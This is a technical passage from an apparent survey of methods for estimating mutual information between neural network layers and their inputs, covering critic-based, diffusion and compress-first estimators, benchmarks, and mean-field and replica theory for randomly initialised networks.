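The exact correction requires at least d_x + d_t independent samples. Activations for successive words of a document are correlated, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of activations and the correction is too small. If the activations aren't Gaussian, the corrected estimate is unbiased for a quantity other than the mutual information, because the formula captures only linear dependence.

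Another common remedy is to shrink the sample covariance towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which weakens both accidental and real correlations. In Rice's simulations, estimates from shrunken matrices fell towards zero as irrelevant coordinates were added, although the true information stayed the same.

Extrapolation works with any estimator. Abdelaleem and colleagues split the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10, and average the estimates over the parts. They fit a straight line to these averages against γ and take its value at γ = 0, which corresponds to infinite data. This assumes a bias proportional to 1/n. If the points curve, they recommend reporting that the estimation failed.

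The curvature check is essential. For the two independent 768-dimensional blocks, the covariance formula gives 32 nats at 10,000 samples and 70 at 5,000, and a straight line through these two points extrapolates to −6 nats rather than the true 0. Extrapolation fails more badly at the ceiling, because a saturated plug-in estimate follows ln n − ln γ, which has no finite limit at γ = 0. It cannot recover 631 nats from estimates between 12.9 and 15.2.

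### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The worst-case distributions above fill the whole k-dimensional space with points that the noise can't blur together. Real activations may be far less spread out. Goldfeld and colleagues give a bound that depends on the actual distribution. The bias of the plug-in entropy is at most D/n, where D is one less than the average of p(t|m)/p(t). Mutual information is the average logarithm of the same ratio.

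If M takes only K different values, D is at most K − 1, regardless of the layer's width. For a layer of 768 units whose activations fall on 1,000 points, the estimate's bias would be at most 0.01 nats with 100,000 samples. If the activations lie on a curved surface of m dimensions, D is roughly the number of patches of size β needed to cover it, so D grows exponentially in m, not k. At β = 0.1, a three-dimensional surface 2 units across in each direction has about 20³ = 8,000 patches. A Gaussian layer of ten units, each with variance 1, has D = 5¹⁰ − 1, about 9.8 million, at β = 0.5.

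Greenewald, Kingsbury and Yu (2023), in *High-Dimensional Smoothed Entropy Estimation via Dimensionality Reduction*, use this structure. They find the d directions of greatest variance by principal component analysis, run the plug-in method on those alone, and treat each remaining direction as pure noise with entropy ½ ln(2πeβ²). Their error bound replaces cᵏ/√n with cᵈ/√n and adds a term, dependent on the variance left out, that more samples don't remove.

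The variance left out has to be small compared with β² in every direction. Suppose one keeps 10 of 768 directions, and each of the 758 discarded directions has a variance of only a tenth of β². If the discarded directions are independent Gaussians, the method misses (758/2) ln 1.1, or about 36 nats.

Greenewald and colleagues tested the method on a noisy network for handwritten digits, with 10,000 samples and either three or five directions. The estimates for the deeper layers were well below ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, and decreased with depth as the data processing inequality requires. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that the estimates had not saturated. The estimates could still be inaccurate, since discarding informative directions would also lower them.

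Abdelaleem and colleagues found the same dependence on hidden dimension with estimators based on trained networks. Their data had 500 coordinates on each side and 4 bits (2.8 nats) of shared information. 256 samples were enough when ten underlying variables carried the information, but with 500 variables the estimates were still far too low at about 100,000 samples. They argue that the required number of samples grows like K²/I, where K is the number of underlying variables and I is the shared information. The covariance formula gives the same scaling, because its bias K²/(2n) drops below I once n exceeds K²/(2I).

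Even in low dimension, a plug-in estimate from n samples cannot exceed ln n. Ten directions, each with a signal variance of 100β², carry 23 nats, so the estimate needs at least 10 billion samples to reach that value. Isotropic input noise also makes the approach less effective, because it pushes the activations off any thin surface. If the noise reaches a 128-unit layer with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction and β is 0.1, the activations vary in all 128 dimensions at scale β, however simple the clean images were.

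## Do estimators based on trained neural networks do better?

Neural estimators do better when a layer and its input share a few nats through a few underlying dimensions, even if both have hundreds of coordinates. At higher information levels, each type fails in a different way. The benchmarks below stop at about 40 nats, but a wide layer can share hundreds of nats with its input when the input noise is small.

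These estimators need only samples of the pair (S, T), and each run of the network with fresh noise supplies one. They don't require a formula for the noise, which makes them attractive for a deterministic network with noisy input, where the plug-in method fails if β = 0.

### Critics

Mutual information is the average of ln r(s,t) over true pairs, where r(s,t) = p(s,t)/(p(s)p(t)) is the factor by which a pair is more common than it would be if S and T were independent. Critic methods learn this ratio in four steps:

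1. Run a batch of B inputs through the network, which gives B true pairs.
2. Shuffle the batch, so that each input sits next to the activations of some other input.
3. Train a second network, the critic c(s,t), to score true pairs high and shuffled pairs low.
4. Put the scores into a formula for the information.

The best possible critic is ln r, up to an additive term that depends on the formula. The table gives the four most common formulas, where E_true is the average over true pairs and E_shuf is the average over shuffled pairs.

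| Method | Estimate of I(S;T) |
|---|---|
| MINE | E_true[c] − ln E_shuf[e^c] |
| NWJ | E_true[c] − E_shuf[e^(c−1)] |
| InfoNCE | average over i of ln[e^c(sᵢ,tᵢ) / ((1/B) Σⱼ e^c(sⱼ,tᵢ))] |
| SMILE | E_true[c] − ln E_shuf[e^c clipped to between e^−τ and e^τ] |

With exact averages, MINE's formula can't exceed the true information. Multiplying p(s)p(t) by e^c and dividing by Z = E_shuf[e^c] gives a joint density. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true joint density from this one is I(S;T) − E_true[c] + ln Z, and a divergence is never negative. NWJ is also a lower bound, because ln Z ≤ Z/e.

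The InfoNCE estimate, like the plug-in estimate, has an upper limit. The numerator is one of the B positive terms averaged in the denominator, so the ratio is at most B and the estimate is at most ln B. For a batch of 128, the limit is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits.

When the layer has known Gaussian noise, one can use the known ln p(t|s) as the critic instead of training a network, and InfoNCE becomes exactly the plug-in estimate with one noise draw per centre. A network is only worth training when that density has no usable formula, as happens after several nonlinear layers with noise at the input.

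### Why the variance explodes

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed that a perfect critic doesn't rescue MINE or NWJ. Both formulas need the average of r over shuffled pairs. Its exact value is 1, but for an average over n sampled pairs

variance ≥ (e^I − 1)/n,

where I is the true information. The proof takes two lines. The average of r² over shuffled pairs equals the average of r over true pairs, since r is the ratio of the two densities. And the average of r over true pairs is at least e to the power of the average of ln r, which is e^I.

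With 128 shuffled pairs, the estimate of a quantity whose true value is 1 therefore has a standard deviation of at least 0.22 when the information is 2 nats, 1.1 at 5 nats and 13 at 10 nats. For jointly Gaussian variables the average of r² is e^(2I), so the standard deviation is already 13 at 5 nats. To keep the variance constant, the batch must grow at least as fast as e^I, and InfoNCE needs a batch of about e^I to raise its ceiling to I. A less accurate critic can have a smaller variance, but it gives a looser bound.

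The same mechanism makes MINE overestimate, even though it is a lower bound in theory. Almost all of the average of r comes from rare shuffled pairs that happen to match. A typical batch contains none of them, so its average is near zero, the logarithm of that average is very negative, and subtracting it pushes the estimate up. *DEMI* (2020), which proposes a rival critic method, tested SMILE and MINE on 20-dimensional Gaussians with a batch size of 64. It drew fresh samples at each of 100,000 training steps, so data was not scarce. At a true value of 30 nats, both grossly overestimated, and SMILE's overestimate grew during training. DEMI's own method also overestimated, but by less.

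Song and Ermon's own remedy, SMILE, clips e^c to limit the variance, but clipping also cuts down the large ratios that bring the average up to 1. The clipped average can be as small as e^−τ, so even a perfect critic can give an estimate up to τ nats too high. At the common setting τ = 5, this error can reach 100% for a layer that holds 5 nats. It is at most 1% for a layer that holds 500 nats, but no one can train a near-perfect critic at 500 nats.

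### Fitting the densities

Generative methods model the distributions themselves. One can fit a model q(t|s) of the layer given the input and a model q(t) of the layer alone, and average the difference of their logarithms over the data. The result is

I(S;T) − (average error of q(t|s)) + (error of q(t)),

with both errors measured as Kullback–Leibler divergences from the true densities. The errors have opposite signs, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, point to a related source of bias: separately fitted models usually contradict each other, because averaging the joint model over one variable doesn't give the model fitted to the other.

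Normalising flows avoid part of this problem. A flow is a reversible network that maps data to a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. Since reversible maps preserve mutual information, we can apply one flow to S and another to T, then estimate the mutual information between their outputs. If the outputs are jointly Gaussian, the covariance formula gives their mutual information.

The covariance formula can fail when each output is Gaussian but the outputs are not jointly Gaussian. Suppose the first output is a standard Gaussian number and the second is the same number with a random sign. Each is Gaussian and their correlation is zero, so the formula gives zero nats. The true information is infinite because their absolute values are always equal. Foresti and colleagues describe a bound for this kind of error. If the fitted joint density has marginals that match the fitted single-variable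 densities, the error in the information is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted joint densities. A richer joint model reduces the divergence but makes the information harder to compute.

Flows have two further drawbacks for network layers. Abdelaleem and colleagues note that flows preserve the number of dimensions, so they need as many samples as the full space requires. Flows also require the activations to have a density. When a layer is wider than its input and β = 0, the activations lie on a surface of zero volume, and a flow can increase its likelihood without limit by concentrating probability around that surface.

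### Information from denoising

Diffusion models, the usual image generators, learn to remove Gaussian noise. This turns out to be enough to compute mutual information, and the noise involved is the isotropic input noise of the earlier sections. Let

Z_γ = √γ S + E,

with E Gaussian of unit variance in every coordinate. Dividing by √γ gives S + E/√γ, which is the noisy input X with σ = 1/√γ. For an input with unit variance, γ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Write mmse(γ) for the minimum mean square error, the smallest average squared error with which anyone can reconstruct S from Z_γ, summed over coordinates. The derivation then runs as follows.

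1. Raising γ by a tiny amount δ is equivalent to taking a second, very noisy look at S. If the variance left in S is v, that look adds ½ ln(1 + δv) ≈ δv/2 nats. On average v is mmse(γ), so the information grows at the rate ½ mmse(γ). Guo, Shamai and Verdú proved in 2005 that this holds for any input distribution.
2. Adding up from zero gives I(S;Z_γ) = ½ ∫ mmse, with the integral running from 0 to γ.
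3. The same argument works for someone who already knows T, with the smaller error mmse(γ|T). It gives the information that Z_γ adds about S once T is known.
4. Z_γ depends on T only through S, so I(T;Z_γ) is the quantity in step 2 minus the quantity in step 3.
5. As γ grows, Z_γ pins S down completely and I(T;Z_γ) approaches I(S;T).

The result is

I(S;T) = ½ ∫₀^∞ [mmse(γ) − mmse(γ|T)] dγ.

Both formulas can be checked on a scalar Gaussian S with variance 1. Its mmse(γ) is 1/(1 + γ), so step 2 gives ½ ln(1 + snr), where snr is the signal-to-noise ratio. For the full formula, let T = S + σE with snr = 1/σ². Given T, S has variance 1/(1 + snr), so mmse(γ|T) = 1/(1 + snr + γ). The integral of mmse(γ) − mmse(γ|T) over γ ≥ 0 is ln(1 + snr), and half of that is again ½ ln(1 + snr). At σ = 0.5 this equals the 0.805 nats found earlier for each coordinate.

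The formula also gives the right answer for a noiseless network that loses no information. There T determines S, so mmse(γ|T) is zero, and for a continuous S the integral diverges, matching the infinite mutual information. But software has to stop the integral at some finite γ. For the scalar Gaussian it would then return ½ ln(1 + γ), which depends only on the stopping point. Stopping early also causes errors when the noise is small: at σ = 0.001 the true value is 6.91 nats, and an integral that ends at γ = 10,000 gives 4.60.

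To use the formula, one trains a denoiser that takes only Z_γ as input and another that also takes T. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the formula to a pretrained image generator to measure how much information a caption gives about an image. *MMG* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a single network as both denoisers and blanks out T half the time in training.

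A trained denoiser's error is the minimum possible error plus some excess. The estimate is therefore I(S;T) plus half the integrated excess of the denoiser without T, minus half that of the denoiser with T. The estimate is too low if the network uses T poorly, and too high if it denoises poorly without T. Both groups acknowledge that the method gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

One variant replaces the gap with the average squared distance between the two denoisers' outputs. The two quantities are equal for perfect denoisers, but the distance is much less noisy because it avoids subtracting two large numbers. With imperfect denoisers, the distance is biased. It is never negative, so when S and T are independent, the estimate is too high unless the two outputs agree exactly. When the mutual information is high, the estimate is too low, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the networks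 smoothing out the sharp differences between the true denoisers. MINDE, an earlier diffusion estimator, similarly integrates the squared distance between two scores (gradients of the log density).

Compute is also an obstacle. Yu and colleagues trained for 290,000 to 390,000 iterations per estimate, and an information curve for five layers at fifty checkpoints would need 250 such runs.

### Compressing first

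If S and T have thousands of coordinates but share information through only a few, one can compress each and apply a classical estimator to the compressed versions. But compressing them separately can discard the shared information. If only one pair of coordinates is dependent among thousands of independent ones, nothing about separate compression favors keeping that pair.

*Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (Gowri, Lun and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains the compressors for the two variables together. Each variable has an encoder with eight outputs. Four decoders reconstruct each variable from its own code and from the other variable's code, so a code is useful only if it also predicts the other variable. The method trains on half the samples, encodes the other half, and passes the codes to the nearest-neighbour estimator of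 Kraskov and colleagues. Abdelaleem and colleagues describe this method as reducing the two variables independently, which is true of ordinary autoencoders but not of this design.

The tests used Gaussian data with up to 5,000 coordinates, of which one to nine were correlated, and true mutual information from 0 to 2 bits. With 2,000 samples, the other estimators failed almost completely beyond 100 coordinates, while the compressed method stayed stable up to 5,000. In a second test, with 1 bit of mutual information in a single correlated coordinate, Gowri and colleagues counted the samples each method needed to come within 0.1 bits. Even 10,000 samples were not enough for the nearest-neighbour method from 13 coordinates, for MINE from 25, or for InfoNCE from 37. The compressed method never needed more than about 4,000. Its advantage disappeared when every coordinate was correlated.

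By the data processing inequality, the codes share no more information than S and T do, but the nearest-neighbour estimate of that information can be too high or too low. A more specific concern for network layers is that squared reconstruction error gives little weight to low-variance directions, which may carry a lot of information, as the ResNet18 filters showed.

### How many dimensions are shared?

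A critic can compress S and T itself by turning them into short vectors and scoring the pair from those vectors alone. Abdelaleem and colleagues build this into the subsampling procedure described in the last section. They lengthen the vectors until the estimate stops rising, then extrapolate as before and add a confidence interval.

Their unusual rule is to stop training when the estimate on held-out data peaks, but to report the estimate on training data from that moment. The training estimate climbs past the true value without any visible kink, while the held-out estimate rises and then falls sharply as the critic memorises the training data. The rule is a heuristic, which they justify by analogy with choosing a kernel width.

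At a true value of 8 bits, with ten underlying variables embedded in 500 coordinates, InfoNCE with a batch of 128 stayed near 7 bits, its upper limit for that batch size. SMILE greatly overestimated the value as the sample grew. Making the short vectors random, with a penalty for deviating from a standard Gaussian, kept SMILE near the true value from about 100 samples upwards. The largest values in the experiments were around 10 bits, or 7 nats.

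They also estimated the information shared by pairs of images. Two distorted pictures of the same digit share only the label, which carries 3.32 bits, and the estimate from 16,384 pairs was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. For noisy natural images in 100 classes, the estimate from a critic on top of a frozen pretrained network levelled off at about 4 bits, while the label carries at most 6.6 bits. They treat that plateau as an empirical ceiling on the information in the images. But by the data processing inequality, features computed by a fixed network can share less information than the images and never more, so the images may share more than 4 bits.

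Isotropic observation noise seems to make all this harder because it fills every coordinate. In *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) hid one or four shared variables in 500 coordinates through a fixed nonlinear network, then added independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate. More noise lowered the estimated information, but the estimate still stopped rising when the vector length reached the true number of shared variables. Standard dimension estimators, which use distances between neighbours, drifted towards 500.

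The number of dimensions needed depended on the critic. A critic that took the dot product of the two vectors needed five dimensions for four Gaussian variables, and many more than one for a single variable with several clusters. Using a small network to combine the two vectors instead removed the need for the extra dimensions.

This helps when noise affects S and T independently, because only shared structure counts. It helps less with estimating how much a layer retains about its clean input. In that case, the shared variables are all the directions of the image that survive into the layer, and a layer of 128 units can have 128 of them. Gulati and colleagues mostly worked with a total of 2 bits.

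### Tests with known answers

Most benchmarks create complicated data with a known answer by starting from a distribution whose mutual information has a formula, then applying a reversible map to each variable, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. Czyż and colleagues built 40 such tasks in 2023 from Gaussian, uniform and heavy-tailed distributions, using maps that include spirals and a "Swiss roll". The true values lie between about 0.2 and 1.7 nats.

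Yu and colleagues trained on 100,000 samples per task. Their best variant, which uses the squared distance between denoisers, succeeded on 39 of the 40 tasks, compared with 35 for MINDE. Abdelaleem and colleagues used 10,000 samples and small critics. On a 25-dimensional spiral with 1.02 nats of mutual information, plain InfoNCE gave 0.70 and their procedure gave 0.97 ± 0.24. On a 50-dimensional Gaussian with 1.62 nats, InfoNCE gave 1.40 and their procedure gave 1.60 ± 0.03.

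The 39 successes come from low-information tasks, and the ranking changed when Yu and colleagues raised the true mutual information to between 10 and 15. The squared-distance variant then underestimated, and the version that subtracts the two errors was the most accurate. This version had been erratic on heavy-tailed data. On one task with a true value of 0.45 nats, its estimates averaged 0.77, with a standard deviation of 1.06. So the better variant depends on how large the mutual information is. Even at high information, the subtracting version was far from exact. On a spiral with a true value of 9.90, the better of two estimates they report was 8.08.

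Reversible maps of Gaussians still don't look much like images. Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, instead pair two different pictures of the same class. If the pictures show only the digits zero and one, equally often, and the digit is always recognisable, the pair shares exactly 1 bit. Tiling ten such pictures into one image gives 10 bits, and flipping some labels gives fractional numbers of bits. They did the same with sentence embeddings of film reviews. The table shows mean squared errors, in squared bits.

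| Data | True bits | NWJ | MINE | InfoNCE | SMILE (τ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Gaussian | 10 | 8.89 | 1.97 | 18.40 | 1.66 |
| Images | 2 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Images | 10 | 1.58 | 3.25 | 16.74 | 8.99 |
| Text | 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Text | 10 | 2.66 | 2.03 | 17.76 | 0.75 |

When the true mutual information is 2 bits, the choice of estimator hardly matters. At 10 bits, InfoNCE is off by about 4 bits on all three kinds of data, as a fixed ceiling on its estimates would produce, and the best estimator depends on the kind of data. A deeper critic didn't help. Enlarging the images to 10,000 pixels didn't reduce accuracy, but it adds only redundant pixels and no new noise. When Lee and Rhee put the digits on unrelated photographs, which doesn't change the true information, accuracy fell sharply once the background exceeded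 about 0.4 of full strength.

In their most important test for this subject, they fed both pictures of a pair through ResNet-50 and estimated the information between the two representations at each layer. The estimates rose with depth, in steps where the layer size changes. Information can't rise with depth in a deterministic network, so the lower-layer estimates were too low. The critic presumably had trouble extracting the class from early features, which contain it in a less accessible form. A plot of such estimates for a real network would appear to show information increasing with depth, and the curve's shape would reflect how hard each layer is for the critic.

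Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, trained a network to estimate mutual information directly from a whole dataset, without using bounds or densities. They trained it on 625,000 small datasets generated from distributions with known mutual information. The datasets have 2 to 32 dimensions and 10 to 500 samples, and the true values range from 0 to 40. The table gives mean squared errors for datasets with 300 to 500 samples.

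| Estimator | Distribution families seen in training | New families |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (Kraskov) | 27 | 43 |
| MINE | 120,000 | 33,000 |
| InfoNCE | 32 | 50 |
| MINDE | 25 | 36 |
| Compress-first (Gowri) | 30 | 46 |
| MIST | 0.28 | 8.8 |

At these sample sizes, MIST is much more accurate than methods that train a new network for each dataset, which have too little data. Its typical error on families it wasn't trained on is still about 3 nats, and more samples didn't reduce it. Those families also come from the same software library as the training families, so real activations could differ more from the training data. A second version of the network outputs intervals. The true value lay above the upper limit 27.5 per cent of the time on new families, compared with 4.3 per cent on training families. The network can't predict values beyond its training range, and Gritsai and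 colleagues advise reducing the data to fewer than 32 dimensions first.

Foresti and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour, critic and diffusion estimators on synthetic data and real images, and concluded that there is "no universal winner". In some setups, the nearest-neighbour methods, which need little computation, outperformed all the others.

### Which method, and how to tell when it fails

The plug-in estimator from the earlier sections is better than the trained ones when the layer has Gaussian noise of known size β and the activations vary in only a few directions, because it doesn't have to learn the noise. The trained estimators are for cases where either condition fails.

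| Situation | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| Up to about 10 dimensions, a few nats | Nearest neighbours |
| Fewer than 500 samples, at most 32 dimensions | MIST, if the data resemble its training data |
| Hundreds of coordinates, few shared dimensions, under about 4 nats | InfoNCE with subsampling, or compress-first |
| The same, 4 to 7 nats | SMILE with random short vectors, or a diffusion estimator |
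| Tens of nats or more | Covariance formula, flow or diffusion estimator, calibrated on a linear layer |

Most wide layers with small input noise belong in the last row. For example, a linear layer that passes on 128 independent Gaussian directions with σ = 0.5 transmits 103 nats. InfoNCE would need a batch of more than 10⁴⁴ pairs to estimate this. The covariance formula with 10,000 samples overestimates it by about 0.8 nats. Flow and diffusion estimators can also handle nonlinear layers, but there is little evidence on their accuracy at 100 nats, and no guarantee. If the layer has no noise of its own and is wider than its input, a diffusion estimator is preferable to a flow because it adds noise to S and needs no density for T.

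Several checks need no known answer. Song and Ermon proposed three of them:

- **Independence.** Shuffle the pairs and estimate again. The answer should be zero.
- **Data processing.** Estimates must not rise with depth, and adding a function of T to T must not change them.
- **Additivity.** Two independent copies of the problem, joined together, should give twice the information.

No estimator passed all three of their own tests on images: independence, data processing and additivity. Methods that fit densities failed the first two when the mutual information was low, and methods that use critics failed additivity when it was high. Yu and colleagues report that their method passes versions of these tests on handwritten digits, but MIST fails data processing and additivity.

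An estimator that returns half the true value passes all of these tests, so passing them is necessary but not sufficient. A network with known noise allows stronger checks. The estimate must not exceed the ceilings given earlier, I(S;X) and, for N images, ln N. Rotating T or rescaling its units must not change the estimate, as long as no noise is added after the rescaling. Doubling the batch must not raise an InfoNCE estimate by ln 2, which would be a sign of saturation, as in the plug-in method. The earlier test on a matching linear layer also works here.

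We can't generally check an estimator by testing whether its estimate of I(S;T) falls as the input noise σ grows, because more noise can increase I(S;T). For example, a ReLU unit whose clean inputs are all negative outputs zero for every input when σ = 0. It carries information about S only when noise pushes some inputs above zero. The estimate has to fall with σ only when the network is invertible.

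## What happens to information in wide networks with random weights?

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers with a known distribution. For such networks, theorists can calculate how much information layers of thousands of units carry about the input, where estimates from samples fail. The calculations become more accurate as layers get wider, but trained weights generally violate the assumptions behind them.

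The standard model is a stack of layers with k units each:

h_ℓ = W_ℓ φ(h_{ℓ−1}) + b_ℓ + βZ.

Here T is h_ℓ, the inputs to the activation functions of layer ℓ. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance σ_w²/k, and the biases are Gaussian with variance σ_b². The first layer acts directly on the input.

### Activations become Gaussian

Each entry of h_ℓ is a sum of k random terms, so in a wide layer it is approximately Gaussian. Its variance q_ℓ depends only on the variance in the layer before:

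q_ℓ = σ_w² E[φ(√q_{ℓ−1} z)²] + σ_b² + β²,

where z is a standard Gaussian number. This is the mean-field approximation, which replaces an average over the units of a layer by its expected value. With tanh units, q_ℓ usually settles within a few layers at a steady value q*.

A second recursion follows two inputs through the same noiseless network. Each layer multiplies a small squared distance between them by

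χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²].

If χ is below 1, all inputs converge to the same activations. If it is above 1, similar inputs move apart. The boundary χ = 1 is called the edge of chaos. For tanh, it is a line that starts at σ_w = 1, σ_b = 0. *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) shows that the depth at which inputs can still be told apart grows without limit near this boundary, and proposes that a network can only be trained if information can pass through it. The paper uses "information" to mean the similarity between inputs, not a quantity measured in nats.

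When each layer adds noise, a network that shrinks the distances between inputs loses information about them. Suppose each weight matrix is a random rotation multiplied by σ_w, the inputs have variance 1, each layer adds noise with standard deviation β = 0.1, and the signals are small enough for tanh to be nearly linear. With σ_w² = 0.5, the signal's variance after ten layers is about 0.001 and the accumulated noise has variance 0.02, so each unit carries 0.024 nats. With σ_w = 1, the signal's variance stays at 1, the noise variance reaches 0.1, and each unit carries 1.20 nats.

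### A bound from linear correlation

Jared Tanner and Giuseppe Ughi, in *Mutual Information of Neural Network Initialisations*, turned the mean-field recursion into a formula for information. They start from the covariance formula, which gives a lower bound when the input is Gaussian, and split q_ℓ into a part a_ℓ that is linearly predictable from the input and a remainder. For Gaussian variables this works out to

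a_ℓ = σ_w² (E[φ′(√q_{ℓ−1} z)])² a_{ℓ−1},

and the information is at least about (k/2) ln[q_ℓ/(q_ℓ − a_ℓ)].

Input noise with standard deviation σ scales a_ℓ by s²/(s² + σ²). If the network loses no other information, the result is again the upper bound from the Gaussian channel.

The formula's value falls when σ_w is small, because the noise β swamps the signal. It also falls when σ_w is large, because tanh saturates and its slope φ′ goes to zero. The activation function matters because χ contains the average squared slope, whereas a_ℓ contains the square of the average slope. These are equal only if the slope is the same everywhere. Every network in the table below has χ = 1, but the linearly predictable share of the variance shrinks at very different rates across them.

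| Activation | σ_w² | σ_b² | Factor per layer | Share left after 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, very small signals | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh, q* = 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.0008 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| tanh, q* = 0.6 | 1.79 | 0.056 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.000001 |

Tanner and Ughi compared the formula with covariances that they estimated from 100,000 random inputs, for tanh networks of 30, 60 and 90 units with β = 0.1. Agreement improved with width and was better at layer 17 than at layer 1. Along the edge of chaos, both the formula and the estimates peaked near σ_w = 1, σ_b = 0.

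The mean-field version is not a true lower bound because it replaces the average log determinant of a covariance matrix with the log determinant of the average matrix, which is larger. The first layer is linear, so its mutual information can be computed exactly. With s = σ_w = 1, σ_b = 0 and β = 0.1, the mean-field formula gives 2.31 nats per unit, but the true value in a wide layer is 1.90 because the singular values of a random Gaussian matrix are very unequal.

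Biases cause an error in the opposite direction. A fixed bias only shifts the first layer and removes no information, but the formula includes σ_b² as noise. Setting σ_b = 0.3 lowers the formula's first-layer value to 1.20 nats per unit, while the true value stays at 1.90. The formula's value is therefore highest at σ_b = 0 partly because of the approximation.

### The peak at dynamical isometry

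Weng, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a closely related lower bound peaks at dynamical isometry, where all singular values of the network's input-output Jacobian are close to 1, so small changes to the input keep their size in every direction. In the proof, each layer multiplies the correlation with the input by σ_w E[φ′(√q* z)], which stays below 1 and approaches 1 only as q* shrinks to zero. For tanh this happens at σ_w = 1, σ_b = 0, where the signals stay in the linear part of the curve.

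The linear-layer formula shows that, with noise only in the representation and a fixed sum of squared singular values, the information is largest when all the singular values are equal. A random rotation therefore reaches the 2.31 nats per unit, while a Gaussian matrix falls short. Gaussian weights also get worse with depth. At σ_w = 1 and σ_b = 0, the mean squared eigenvalue of JJᵀ is L + 1 after L layers, but it stays at 1 with rotations.

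Weng and colleagues tested the prediction on tanh networks of several widths and depths, using both kinds of weights, and inputs both at and away from their steady variance. They estimated the covariances from data and computed the bound for a range of σ_w and σ_b values. The bound was highest near the isometry point, as predicted.

They conclude that the mutual information is highest at the isometry point because its lower bound is highest there, which does not follow. Without layer noise, a tanh network of constant width loses no information for almost all weights, so the mutual information is the same at the isometry point and far from it. The bound is lower away from that point because it only detects linear dependence. The conclusion is more plausible for networks with noise in every layer, where stretching some directions and shrinking others does lose information.

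The same group also objects that classical mean-field theory treats the correlation between an input coordinate and a unit as a Gaussian variable, which could exceed 1. For an image of 784 pixels, the standard deviation of that correlation is at most about 0.036, so a value above 1 would be at least about 28 standard deviations from the mean. The objection is formally right but makes no practical difference for inputs of this size.

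Infinite-width formulas are least reliable for deep, narrow networks. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, treats the logarithm of the distance between two inputs as a random walk from layer to layer. At the mean-field boundary between order and chaos, each layer multiplies the squared distance by a random factor that averages about 1, but the product of many such factors is usually well below 1. For tanh networks with bias variance σ_b² = 0.05, the typical squared distance shrinks by a factor of about e^(−1.68ℓ/k) over ℓ layers of width k. This leaves 8 per cent of the squared distance after 96 layers of 64 units, and 97 per cent after 20 layers of 1,000 units. Raising the weight variance σ_w² by about 8/k compensates for the shrinkage.

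### The replica formula

A method from statistical physics captures nonlinear dependence too. *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, by Marylou Gabrié and colleagues, uses it to derive a formula for the entropy of any layer and for the information between neighbouring layers. The paper assumes that the input coordinates are independent, that all layers are large, and that each weight matrix has the form USV, where U and V are independent random rotations and S holds arbitrary singular values. The rotations must also be independent across layers. Independent Gaussian weights satisfy this condition, but trained weights generally do not unless training keeps the rotations fixed.

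The simplest case is one linear layer with independent Gaussian weights of variance σ_w²/d, where d is the number of inputs and α = k/d. The formula treats each input coordinate as if it passed through a private Gaussian channel with signal-to-noise ratio γ. The other coordinates are also uncertain, and what remains unknown about them acts as extra noise. If m is the mean squared error with which the private channel reveals a coordinate, then γ must satisfy

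γ = ασ_w² / (β² + σ_w² m).

The information per input coordinate is

i(γ) + (α/2) ln(1 + σ_w² m/β²) − γm/2,

where i(γ) is the information that the private channel carries. For Gaussian inputs of variance 1, i(γ) = ½ ln(1 + γ) and m = 1/(1 + γ). With α = σ_w = 1 and β = 0.1, the solution is γ = 9.51, although a coordinate sent alone would have a ratio of 100. The three terms are 1.176, 1.176 and −0.452, and they add up to the exact value of 1.90 nats.

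With ℓ layers, the calculation becomes a search over 4ℓ numbers, each step of which needs only one- or two-dimensional integrals. The cost does not grow with the width of the layers. But the replica method itself is not rigorous, and mathematicians have proved the result only in particular cases:

- **One nonlinear layer.** *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) proves it for independent weights, which need not be Gaussian.
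- **One linear layer with dependent weights.** *The Mutual Information in Random Linear Estimation Beyond i.i.d. Matrices* (2018) proves it for certain matrix products and states the general rotation-invariant case as a conjecture. Li, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Random linear estimation with rotationally-invariant designs*, prove that case when the squared singular values lie in a narrow range or the noise is strong enough.
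- **Several nonlinear layers.** Gabrié and colleagues prove it for two layers with independent Gaussian weights. Chen and Xia (2021), in *Free energy of multi-layer generalized linear models*, extend the result to any number of layers, with bounded inputs and with activation functions that are bounded and very smooth. Tanh qualifies and ReLU does not.

None of these proofs covers several nonlinear layers with general singular values, which is the case needed to follow a network through training.

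Gabrié and colleagues also used the formula to check sample-based estimators. They took two random layers of 1,000 units, added noise of variance 10⁻⁵ before each activation function, and varied the size of the weights a hundredfold. With 1,000 samples, a kernel estimator and a nearest-neighbour estimator consistently overestimated the entropy for linear layers and for hardtanh, a piecewise linear version of tanh. The estimates barely changed from one sample to the next, so the error could not be detected from their scatter.

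The activation function also changed the effect of weight size. With hardtanh, the entropy and the information about the input rose as the weights grew, then fell as units saturated. With ReLU, both only rose, and the entropy rose half as fast as in a linear network because about half the units are off. For a tanh network without biases, Tanner and Ughi found that the replica formula and their bound both peak at an intermediate weight size but disagree when the weights are small.

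### Do untrained networks discard nearly everything?

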